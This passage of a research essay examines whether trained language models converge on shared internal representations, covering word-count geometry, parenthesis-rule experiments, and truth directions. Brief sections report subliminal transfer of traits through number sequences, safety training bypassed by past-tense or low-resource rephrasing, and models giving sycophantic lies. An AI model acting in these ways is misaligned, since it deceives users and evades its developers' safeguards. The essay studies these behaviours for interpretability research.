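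To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that images no longer matched their captions, and repeated the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure based on canonical correlation also lost its upward trend.

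Another score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. This score is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, which would be about 1% by chance. However, the models did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that representations converge on "who is near whom", which they say refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest.

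The trend held for nearest neighbours, which even distribution-equivalent models need not share, and disappeared for canonical correlation, which is perfect between such models under the diversity condition. This is not what the equivalence theorems would suggest, but it doesn't contradict them, because an image model and a language model don't predict the same things and no theorem covers the comparison. Still, it means that the trend in neighbours is not evidence that close predictions lead to linearly related embeddings. If neighbours do converge, something beyond equal predictions must be the cause, such as a shared bias in training or the structure of the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models alone are unlikely to explain alignment, since a representation depends on both the trained model and the data that a researcher feeds into it.

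Comparisons among language models give less support to the idea of convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) covers models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and reports an average CKA score of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the shared transformer architecture and concludes that learning makes representations more distinct. Some of the similarity may also come from the inputs, since sparse autoencoders find so much structure in random networks. A score of 0.6 between two trained language models is therefore not by itself a sign that they learned the same thing.

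Those models differ in size and training data, so they don't isolate the effect of a random start. *Logic Before Language* (2026) comes closer, with three seeds of the same model trained on 10 billion tokens each. It compares the layers within each network, and the pattern of similarities was very similar across seeds. But two networks can have the same pattern, such as layer 5 resembling layer 6 more than layer 12, even if layer 5 of one is quite unlike layer 5 of the other. The runs also began from transformer blocks already trained on formal derivations, so they were not independent from the start.

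*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses a more direct design. For each of three objectives, it trains ten GPT models from different seeds and, at each layer, correlates the pattern of dissimilarities between inputs across all 45 pairs of models. But these dissimilarities can change under a linear map, so a low correlation would not be evidence against the distribution view. Testing that view would require measuring both the linear similarity of the final embeddings and the difference in predictions for the same pairs of models.

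Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that several studies report linear similarity between networks trained in the ordinary way. Since a small KL divergence guarantees so little, they suggest that something else contributes to the similarity, perhaps the dynamics of early training. If so, the similarity would depend on how people train networks as well as on the training text. The final embeddings and logits of the Pythia models trained from different seeds are available without any new training. A researcher could use them to test whether the pairs with the smallest logit distance also have the embeddings that a linear map aligns best, and whether KL divergence predicts the alignment any worse.

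## How far the training data determines what a network learns

The equivalence theorems take a network's predictions as given, so they can't support the distribution view's other assumption, that the text determines the predictions of every network that learns it well. If that assumption is false, two networks could learn the same text equally well but make different predictions in some contexts, and their linear properties could then differ without contradicting any theorem.

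Some of the best evidence for the assumption comes from researchers who calculated the shape of a network's representations from word counts.

### From word counts to a circle of months

When researchers plot a language model's activations for the names of the twelve months, the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often words occur near each other.

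Their mathematics describes word embedding models such as word2vec, which are simpler than today's language models and give each word a fixed vector. These models learn only from pairs of words. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together in a short window of text, and let P_i be the overall probability of word i. For each pair, training pulls the dot product of the two vectors towards

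M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

This score is positive if the words occur together more often than by chance, and negative if less often. If the vectors have enough coordinates and the table of scores meets a technical condition, the dot products match the scores exactly.

Suppose the score for two months depends only on the time between them, so January and March have the same score as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and it holds approximately in Wikipedia.

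Suppose each of the four seasons has a score of 1 with itself, 0.2 with each neighbouring season and −0.6 with the opposite one, and that these scores are the dot products of the seasons' vectors. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their dot products with themselves, minus twice their dot product with each other. That gives 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6 for neighbours and 1 + 1 + 1.2 = 3.2 for opposites. The four points form a square with the seasons in order around it, because the squared distance between opposites is twice that between neighbours.

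With twelve months the shape has more dimensions. In a table whose entries depend only on the distance around a cycle, the eigenvectors (the vectors that the table merely rescales) are sine and cosine waves. The coordinates of the word vectors are these waves, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For month number t, the first two coordinates are

a₁ cos(2πt/12) and a₁ sin(2πt/12),

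which trace a circle once a year. The next two have size a₂ and go round twice a year, and so on. In Wikipedia the scores fall off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. With many evenly spaced words, and apart from a factor that all the waves share, this gives

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where a larger σ means a slower fall. If σ is 1, then a₁² is about 3.7 times a₂² and about 8 times a₃². A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in the other dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve.

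To check the theory, Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They also took activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Both sets of plots closely resembled the calculated curves for months and years. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size, because real word counts violate the technical condition.

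Some of the mismatches also have identifiable causes. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that the symmetry breaks down there. That supports the distribution view, since the kinks come from a peculiarity of the text. Gemma, however, has similar activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 because it processes each digit as a separate token. That similarity comes from its developers' choice of tokenization, and a model that processed each year as a single token might not have it.

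### What else the circle depends on

The circle survives a surprisingly large change to the word counts. Karkada and colleagues replaced the counts for every pair of months with the values that chance would produce, as if months never attracted or avoided each other. In embeddings with 1,000 coordinates, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when choosing the axes of the plot, because its other meaning disturbs its vector.)

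The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs near "December" more often than near "August". The time of year affects a large part of the table, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely alters the largest eigenvectors. Adding just ten highly seasonal words to the months recovered the circle, but adding the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

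This complicates experiments that train the same architecture on different text. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would not destroy the circle, because other statistics in the text also carry the concept. Someone who saw the circle survive might wrongly conclude that it came from the architecture or from the analyst's method. A fair test has to change all of these statistics, which may be hard to list in advance.

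But the word counts determine the circle only in combination with a particular way of training. Word2vec-style models learn two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. As with embeddings and unembeddings, an invertible matrix can transform the word vectors without changing their dot products with the context vectors, provided the context vectors change to compensate. The matrix could stretch the circle into an ellipse, or enlarge the ripples until the plot no longer showed a circle. Karkada and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about the starting weights, which keeps the two sets of vectors in balance throughout training.

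Explanations of why networks represent concepts linearly also tend to involve both the text and the training method. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, attribute linear representations to the next-token objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes concepts as principal components of training-data statistics, but also studies how optimisation arranges them. On these accounts, two networks trained on the same text in different ways may represent its concepts differently.

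### Facts that occur often enough

The theory about the months concerns single words and is exact only for word embeddings. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether word counts affect how full-sized language models recall facts.

They used the hidden-layer version of relational linearity, which Hernandez and others had introduced. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", a researcher fits a linear map, plus a constant vector, from the activation of a subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer to the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The researcher then uses the map to edit the subject's activation, to try to make the model give another musician's instrument, such as "guitar". The causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

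Merullo and colleagues did this for 24 factual relations in three models whose training data is public. They counted how often each subject and object occurred together in that data. Across relations, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Above a certain average count, which varied between models, the score was nearly always above 0.9.

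| Model | Training data | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | Dolma | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | The Pile | About 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | Dolma | About 4,000 |

The OLMo thresholds applied throughout training. After 41 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens, relations that had passed the threshold were very likely to have a good linear map.

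These results connect hidden layers to the training text, which the equivalence theorems can't do. But they are correlations. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with some facts made rarer, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. The two OLMo models also count against the strongest version of the distribution view. Both learned from Dolma, but the smaller one needed about four times as many co-occurrences. A relation whose pairs occur together 2,000 times may have a nearly perfect linear map in one model and a poor one in the other. The difference in size could be the cause, but three models are too few to establish that.

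A model can also learn a fact without a good linear map for it. With five examples in its prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations occurred together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse inference, estimating word counts from a model's internals. They fitted a statistical model to the linear maps in OLMo and applied it to GPT-J without using any counts from GPT-J's training data. The estimated frequency was within a factor of ten of the truth for 65% of the objects, compared with 42% for a version that used only GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers, and 31% for guessing the average. The linear maps therefore contained information about the training text that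 those few probabilities lacked, although GPT-J's full predictive distribution might have contained it too.

Individual estimates could be very unreliable. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The object's frequency is the same in both cases, so part of the result depended on which example the analysts chose.

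### What the training loss leaves open

Even a network that learns the text perfectly has room to vary. For texts x drawn from the training distribution, the expected training loss is

L = −E[ Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) ],

so each context affects the loss in proportion to how often it occurs. A context with zero probability has no effect. Two networks can therefore have exactly the same expected loss and give completely different predictions after such a context, whereas the equivalence theorems require them to agree there too. Testing on held-out text doesn't help, because it comes from the same distribution.

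In practice the gap is wider, because most long contexts a network encounters in use never occurred word for word in its training data, even if the process behind the data could have produced them. The network has to generalise, and a low average loss shows only that it does so well in typical cases.

Tokens that never occur in a given context create a related problem. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "a" and "b", and only "b" ever follows a certain context in the training distribution. If the network's score for "b" exceeds its score for "a" by 10, it gives "b" a probability of 99.995%. A lead of 20 raises this to 99.9999998%, and a bigger lead lowers the loss further. The network never reaches the minimum, since it can't give "a" a probability of exactly zero. How large the lead becomes depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights, neither of which is a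 property of the text.

The limited capacity that Marconato and colleagues worried about can also let networks trained on the same data learn different things. In a model with a single coordinate, the log-ratios of two tokens a and b against a reference token are f(x)·g₀(a) and f(x)·g₀(b), where every quantity is a single number, so one log-ratio is always a fixed multiple of the other. If a is common in texts about winter and b is common in formal texts, the coordinate can't track both season and formality. If the two patterns are also equally common and equally strong, a network that tracks only season has the same loss as one that tracks only formality. A probe for season would succeed in the first network and fail in the second, although both learned from the same text and predict it equally well.

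Real models have thousands of coordinates, so they can represent far more than one pattern. But if human text contains more patterns than they can represent, they must leave some out. The loss should favour common, predictable patterns, which suggests that networks will share those and differ mainly in patterns that barely affect the loss. That would fit the frequency results for facts, although other explanations are possible.

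### One training set and two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. They deliberately used training data in which two rules gave the right label for every example, then looked at which rule different networks followed. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

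| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Type used in training, labelled true |
| `()))` | False | False | Type used in training, labelled false |
| `())(` | True | False | Type used only for the final test |

One study trained 270 networks on the same 200,000 strings, showing each network every string five times. The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied in weight decay (a penalty on large weights), starting weights and the order of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the two types used in training.

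The final test used 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six networks labelled all of the strings true, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of those networks had only one layer. Another 28 networks, all with two or three layers, came close to following the nesting rule, labelling at least 90% of the strings false. Many others fell in between, and only three followed the nesting rule without exception.

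Eighteen one-layer networks instead gave nearly identical answers on the test strings, depending on whether the first parenthesis was an opening one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for the ordinary strings, where it would have failed on half the negative examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of input. All 18 networks were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network.

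The number of layers and the weight decay had the largest influence on which rule a network learned. Architecture also mattered, since LSTMs, an older type of network that processes its input one token at a time, all tended towards the nesting rule. Chance played a role too. When two networks differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their data, the shares of test strings they labelled false often differed by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90.

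A second experiment is closer to ordinary language modelling. Li and colleagues analysed 79 next-token predictors that had learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

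All 79 models handled ordinary examples perfectly, and they differed essentially only in their starting weights and data order. On sentences like the one about the dog, they split into two groups, one for each rule, so the same text and architecture had led to different predictive distributions. In line with the "all or none" theorem, a linear property could hold in every model in one group and in none in the other, and the training text would not explain the difference.

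In both experiments, the training data left out the examples that would have settled the question, but ordinary English text includes some of them, such as questions about dogs that don't sing. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Qin and others in which the mix of sentences in the training data determined whether models learned a hierarchical rule or a surface shortcut. Large and varied text should leave fewer questions open, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that random variation matters less in larger models. The premise that text determines predictions is therefore more plausible for common constructions in a large model than for unusual requests, but nobody has measured where the boundary lies.

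### What the attention heads predicted

All the networks labelled the ordinary strings almost perfectly, so their labels gave little indication of which rule a network would follow. Li and colleagues asked whether the networks' internals on the same strings would give a better indication.

Li and colleagues examined the attention from the end of each string to the individual parentheses. A position violates the nesting rule if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones by that point. In some networks, an attention head consistently separated these violations from the other positions by attending more to one group than the other. They call a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

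Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the test strings false, as the nesting rule requires. But about a third of the networks that labelled most test strings false had no such head.

Li and colleagues also tested their predictions on networks they had set aside. They scored a method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

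| Information used | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone gave the best predictions when the researchers had already seen networks with the same settings. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the networks' internals still helped.

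To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues ablated them, replacing each head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. The result depended on which kind of hierarchical head a network used on the test strings. Some heads always attended to violations, and ablating them made the network's behaviour less consistent with the nesting rule, as expected if the heads carry it out. Others attended to violations only if the last parenthesis was itself a violation, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Ablating these heads made the behaviour more consistent with the rule, so they interfered with it even though their presence was a sign that a network would follow it.

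The results of ablation, which tested how much the attention patterns mattered, also failed to carry over from familiar strings to new ones. Ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average on ordinary strings, but its effect on the test strings was often large, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues propose that networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

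On ordinary strings, some attention heads switched targets according to the last parenthesis. A quarter of these heads attended consistently to violations on the test strings. A researcher who had named one of them after its behaviour on the training distribution would have given it the wrong name for the new inputs.

In the question-forming models, the comparable sign was an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. Of the models that followed the hierarchical rule, 85% had such a head, and 76% of the models with such a head followed the rule. Disabling it had almost no effect on ordinary or new sentences.

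These results support the network view on practical grounds. Averaging over random seeds to find what the training text determines would have discarded the differences that predicted each network's behavior. But studying a single network could not have revealed that the heads were informative. Li and colleagues had to compare many networks to discover that a head can indicate a rule without carrying it out, and nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a large language model to compare.

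### Traits in number sequences

Subliminal learning is a more puzzling case, in which a network learns something that its training text doesn't appear to contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and others, in which a teacher model is given an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those sequences, which never mention cats, sometimes develops a preference for cats too. Cloud and others found the effect reliably in models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

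The instruction presumably changed the probabilities of the numbers, so a defender of the distribution view can reply that the information was in the text. But it is hard to see why every network that learns those numbers should develop a preference for cats.

A simplified calculation shows how shared starting weights could matter. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ to them. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on number sequences respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with Δ is a positive multiple of |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So imitating the numbers moves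 the student at least partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the numbers. This may not hold for a student with different starting weights, because the same Δ could have quite different effects in its network.

The calculation is only suggestive because the teachers in the experiment got their traits from an instruction rather than a change in weights. The evidence from pretraining is also mixed. A shared random initialization affected the transfer of preferences in the Pythia models but had no detectable effect in the OLMo models.

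The student's training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the GPT models. If the explanation is right, the same number sequences could pass on a trait under one fine-tuning method but not another.

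### Which training distribution?

The question is also harder for chat models because they don't have a single training distribution. A chat model first learns to predict a large collection of text, then goes through post-training, which usually includes both instruction tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning.

Post-training changes the predictive distribution. After "What is the capital of France?", a base model might give a high probability to another question, because quizzes often list several in a row, while a chat model should strongly favour an answer. The two models therefore aren't distribution-equivalent, and the theorems don't guarantee that a linear property of one will hold in the other. It may still hold, because the chat model started from the base model's weights. But "the training text explains this property" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies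 pretraining or post-training, and the relevant stage may well differ between a truth direction and a refusal direction.

Pooling the text from all the stages doesn't solve the problem, because the order matters. Biderman and colleagues note that data influences a model's behaviour more if it comes later in training. The OLMo study found that a linear map appeared once a fact had occurred often enough, whether that was early or late. This doesn't contradict their point, because the study followed ordinary pretraining runs, in which the counts grew as training went on, and didn't compare models that saw the same facts only at the beginning or only at the end.

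Post-training also covers far fewer contexts than pretraining. Biderman and colleagues cite several cases where safety training fails, such as when a user rephrases a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into a language with little training data. This may be because the safety examples constrained the model's responses to typical requests but left its responses to unusual ones open, much as the parenthesis data did. If so, a finding about how a model handles harmful requests might apply only to phrasings that resemble the safety examples.

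Reinforcement learning raises a deeper problem for the distribution view, because the text a network learns from depends on the network and changes with it. The model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two models with different starting weights would respond differently to the same prompts and so learn from different text. Retraining such a model "on the same data" could mean reusing the responses from the first run or letting the new model generate its own. Only reusing the responses holds the text fixed, but generating new ones is closer to how developers train the next model.

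## Truth and refusal directions compared across models

Truth and refusal are good test cases for the three views because researchers have looked for directions for both in several model families and tried to steer models with them. The two also probably come from different stages of training. Web text contains many true and false claims, so a model could learn to tell them apart in pretraining, whereas developers teach chat models to decline harmful requests mainly in post-training. If the distribution view is right, truth directions should recur in models that learned from similar web text, and refusal directions should depend more on each developer's post-training data.

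### Truth in three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where in the network to look for a representation of truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a list of labelled claims that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto, for which the claim is true. Replacements at three places moved the answer towards TRUE: the city's name, the end of the claim, and the end of the prompt, where the model had already computed its answer. They took their truth direction from the full stop at the end of the claim, at layer 15. The 70-billion-parameter model collected information at the full stop for claims about cities but not for claims about Spanish words, so the right place to look depended on both the model and the statements.

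The three LLaMA-2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta presumably trained them on much the same text. Yet they represented sentences such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" differently. In the smallest model, the sentences clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true sentences separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" sentences. In the largest model, both kinds of sentence separated along a common direction. So the text alone did not determine the structure, and size seems to have mattered too, as it may have for the OLMo models' recall of facts.

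Garg compared these probes with a classifier given only a sentence's wording. After training on "larger" sentences, the wording classifier mislabeled every "smaller" sentence, presumably because it had learned that a big first number means "true". On the same test, the probe in the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, and the probe in the largest model 55%. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe may therefore have relied on the size of the numbers.

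Wording cannot explain another result. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly labelled 97% of the claims about Spanish words in both models, compared with 49% for the wording classifier. Sentences about numbers contain no information about Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have relied on something the models had learned. This counts against the simplest form of the analyst view, that the pattern was already in the sentences.

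### Two truth directions in six models

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, looked for the same structure in other model families. They wanted to explain why probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones, and they proposed that the activation for a statement about topic i is approximately

μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

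For plain statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements, it is 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on plain statements will therefore learn roughly t_G + t_P, and how well it separates negated statements depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two vectors have the same length, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it labels them the wrong way round.

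Bürger and colleagues estimated the vectors from statements on six topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. They measured how often a random true statement scores above a random false one along a direction, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, t_G scored 0.98. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", although they estimated it only from simple English statements. Two dimensions captured most of the variation related to truth, but that was only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations.

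"Truth is Universal" reports a similar pair of directions in five more models: the Llama-3-8B base model at layer 12, Mistral-7B-Instruct at layer 13, LLaMA-2-13B-chat at layer 14, Gemma-7B-Instruct at layer 16 and Gemma-2-27B-Instruct at about layer 20. Only the two Llama-3 models share weights. "Universal" means that the same pattern recurs across models, though each model has its own vectors at its own layer.

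This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that truth directions are accidents of single training runs. It is less helpful for choosing between the other explanations, because the six models are all transformers, received the same statements, and probably learned from overlapping web text. Part of the agreement also comes from the method, since fitting two vectors to statements that vary in truth and negation will return two vectors in any network. The informative findings are that t_G works on topics left out of the fit and that a third dimension adds little. Bürger and colleagues ran no interventions, so they did not test whether the models use either direction.

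### How the directions change with depth

Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for more of the variation than t_P, whose share declined.

These numbers fit the formula for |t_G|² − |t_P|², which should be negative in early layers, about zero at layer 12 and positive later. Probes trained on plain statements show the same pattern, labelling negated statements backwards in early layers and correctly in later ones. Marks and Tegmark had seen this sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements about cities start out opposite, become perpendicular and then align.

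Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there. According to Poulis and colleagues, the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage that this layer happened to capture. The number of truth dimensions therefore depends partly on which layer the analyst chooses. The progression from one direction to the other may be the more general finding, since it appears in two models that Meta trained separately.

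Not every model completes the progression. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its results suggest that finding a consistent truth direction depends more on the model than on the type of probe, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. This is compatible with the distribution view if better predictors capture more of the text's structure, but a truth direction found in a large model may not exist in a small one trained on the same data.

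### New tasks and new kinds of lie

Truth probes also transfer poorly to some harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues tested arithmetic and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes could read the truth of these statements only much later in the network than that of simple facts. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore had some readable information about the longer lists, but along a different direction.

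*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a broader failure. Its probes were trained on seven datasets to tell a model's correct answers from its errors. The directions from different tasks were largely perpendicular, and the probes transferred only between similar tasks. These probes classified answers the model had produced, whereas Marks and Tegmark's classified statements the researchers had supplied, and a network might not represent the two in the same way.

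In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They worked mainly with layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

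They also question the use of angles to compare truth directions. Their alternative measure for two probe vectors w_A and w_B is

w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the vectors are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the second coordinate of the activations never varies. The vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.98, but the probes rank every statement identically, so the measure is 1.

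Across pairs of datasets, the new measure explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close relationship is not very surprising, because the measure compares the transferred probe's scores with those of a probe that already works on the test data. The measure is also better for comparing networks because, unlike an angle, it stays the same under an invertible linear map of the activations if the probe vectors change to compensate. Perpendicular vectors are therefore weak evidence that two tasks involve separate notions of truth, and a probe's failure to transfer is stronger evidence.

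When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it performed well on every dataset, including the sycophantic lies. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one dataset fail to find it. But a jointly trained probe could also succeed without a shared representation. Suppose truth about science affects only the first coordinate of the activations and truth about sycophancy affects only the second. The vector (1, 1) then works for both, but a probe trained on science would learn (1, 0) and score at chance on sycophancy. Transfer from one dataset to another is therefore better evidence of a shared representation than success after joint training. Ying and colleagues found such transfer among their five types of truth.

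Ying and colleagues' steering results make the doubt more serious. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with general and specialised directions and measured the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability on 1,024 factual questions. The specialised directions raised the ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specialised ones, which would make it useful for detecting falsehoods but not for steering.

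These effects are much smaller than those Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2. On their scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as confident as for a true claim), a direction taken from plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the largest one. But Marks and Tegmark had the model label claims TRUE or FALSE, while Ying and colleagues tested factual recall, and a network could use a truth direction for labelling but hardly at all for recall.

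Post-training also changes how the directions relate to each other. In the Llama base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, they scored 0.59 and 0.62. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen models. The chat models started from the base models' weights, so something in post-training must have caused the drop, but the comparison doesn't show which data caused it.

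The reverse result, agreement between related models, is less informative. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) identifies attention heads associated with truthful answers in a base model and uses the same heads in its descendants. For example, it applies head scores from LLaMA-2-7B to Vicuna-7B, and from Qwen2.5 to versions that also process images. Agreement is expected here because each descendant inherited these heads from its base model.

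### The condition for the all-or-none theorem

None of these findings shows that the all-or-none theorem of Marconato and colleagues applies to truth. It applies only if a single linear readout can recover, for every statement, the model's answer to an appended question such as "Is this true?" from the final embedding of the statement alone.

Under the diversity condition, such a readout depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that could follow the statement. For example, the model might give "Actually" or "No" slightly more probability after a false statement. A fixed combination of such differences would have to match the model's later choice between "yes" and "no" exactly. The match could fail even in a model that answers perfectly, because the model can work out the answer after reading the question.

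Truth probes are usually trained on hidden layers to predict a researcher's labels, so they don't test this condition. A researcher could test it fairly easily in an open model by recording the final embedding of each statement, appending the question, recording the log-ratio of "yes" to "no", and fitting a linear map from the embedding to the log-ratio. The map should then predict the log-ratio on new topics and negated statements. If it failed badly, the theorem would imply that it fails in every equivalent model too.

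Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, because its prompts ended with "This statement is:". Changing the activations at the end of a claim changed how the model later labelled it. But the direction was in a hidden layer, and the experiment measured an average effect, while the theorem requires equality for every statement.

When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the resulting truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one they found for the same network and statements without the question. Differently worded questions gave similar directions to each other. The change in direction doesn't show that the property fails, because the theorem concerns whether a linear readout exists. The theorem also concerns a question that comes after the statement, while here the question came before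 it.

### Truth and what the text treats as true

On the distribution view, the truth direction comes from regularities in text, so it should follow what writers treat as true, which is sometimes false.

Marks and Tegmark ruled out one simple version of this idea, that the direction measures how probable a sentence is. The correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence was −0.63 for negated claims about cities and −0.89 for negated claims about Spanish words. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. This helps explain why their probe for likely text could do worse than chance as a truth classifier.

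A body of text can treat a claim as true even if some sentences expressing it are improbable. Marks and Tegmark can't test for this because the statements they use are uncontroversial.

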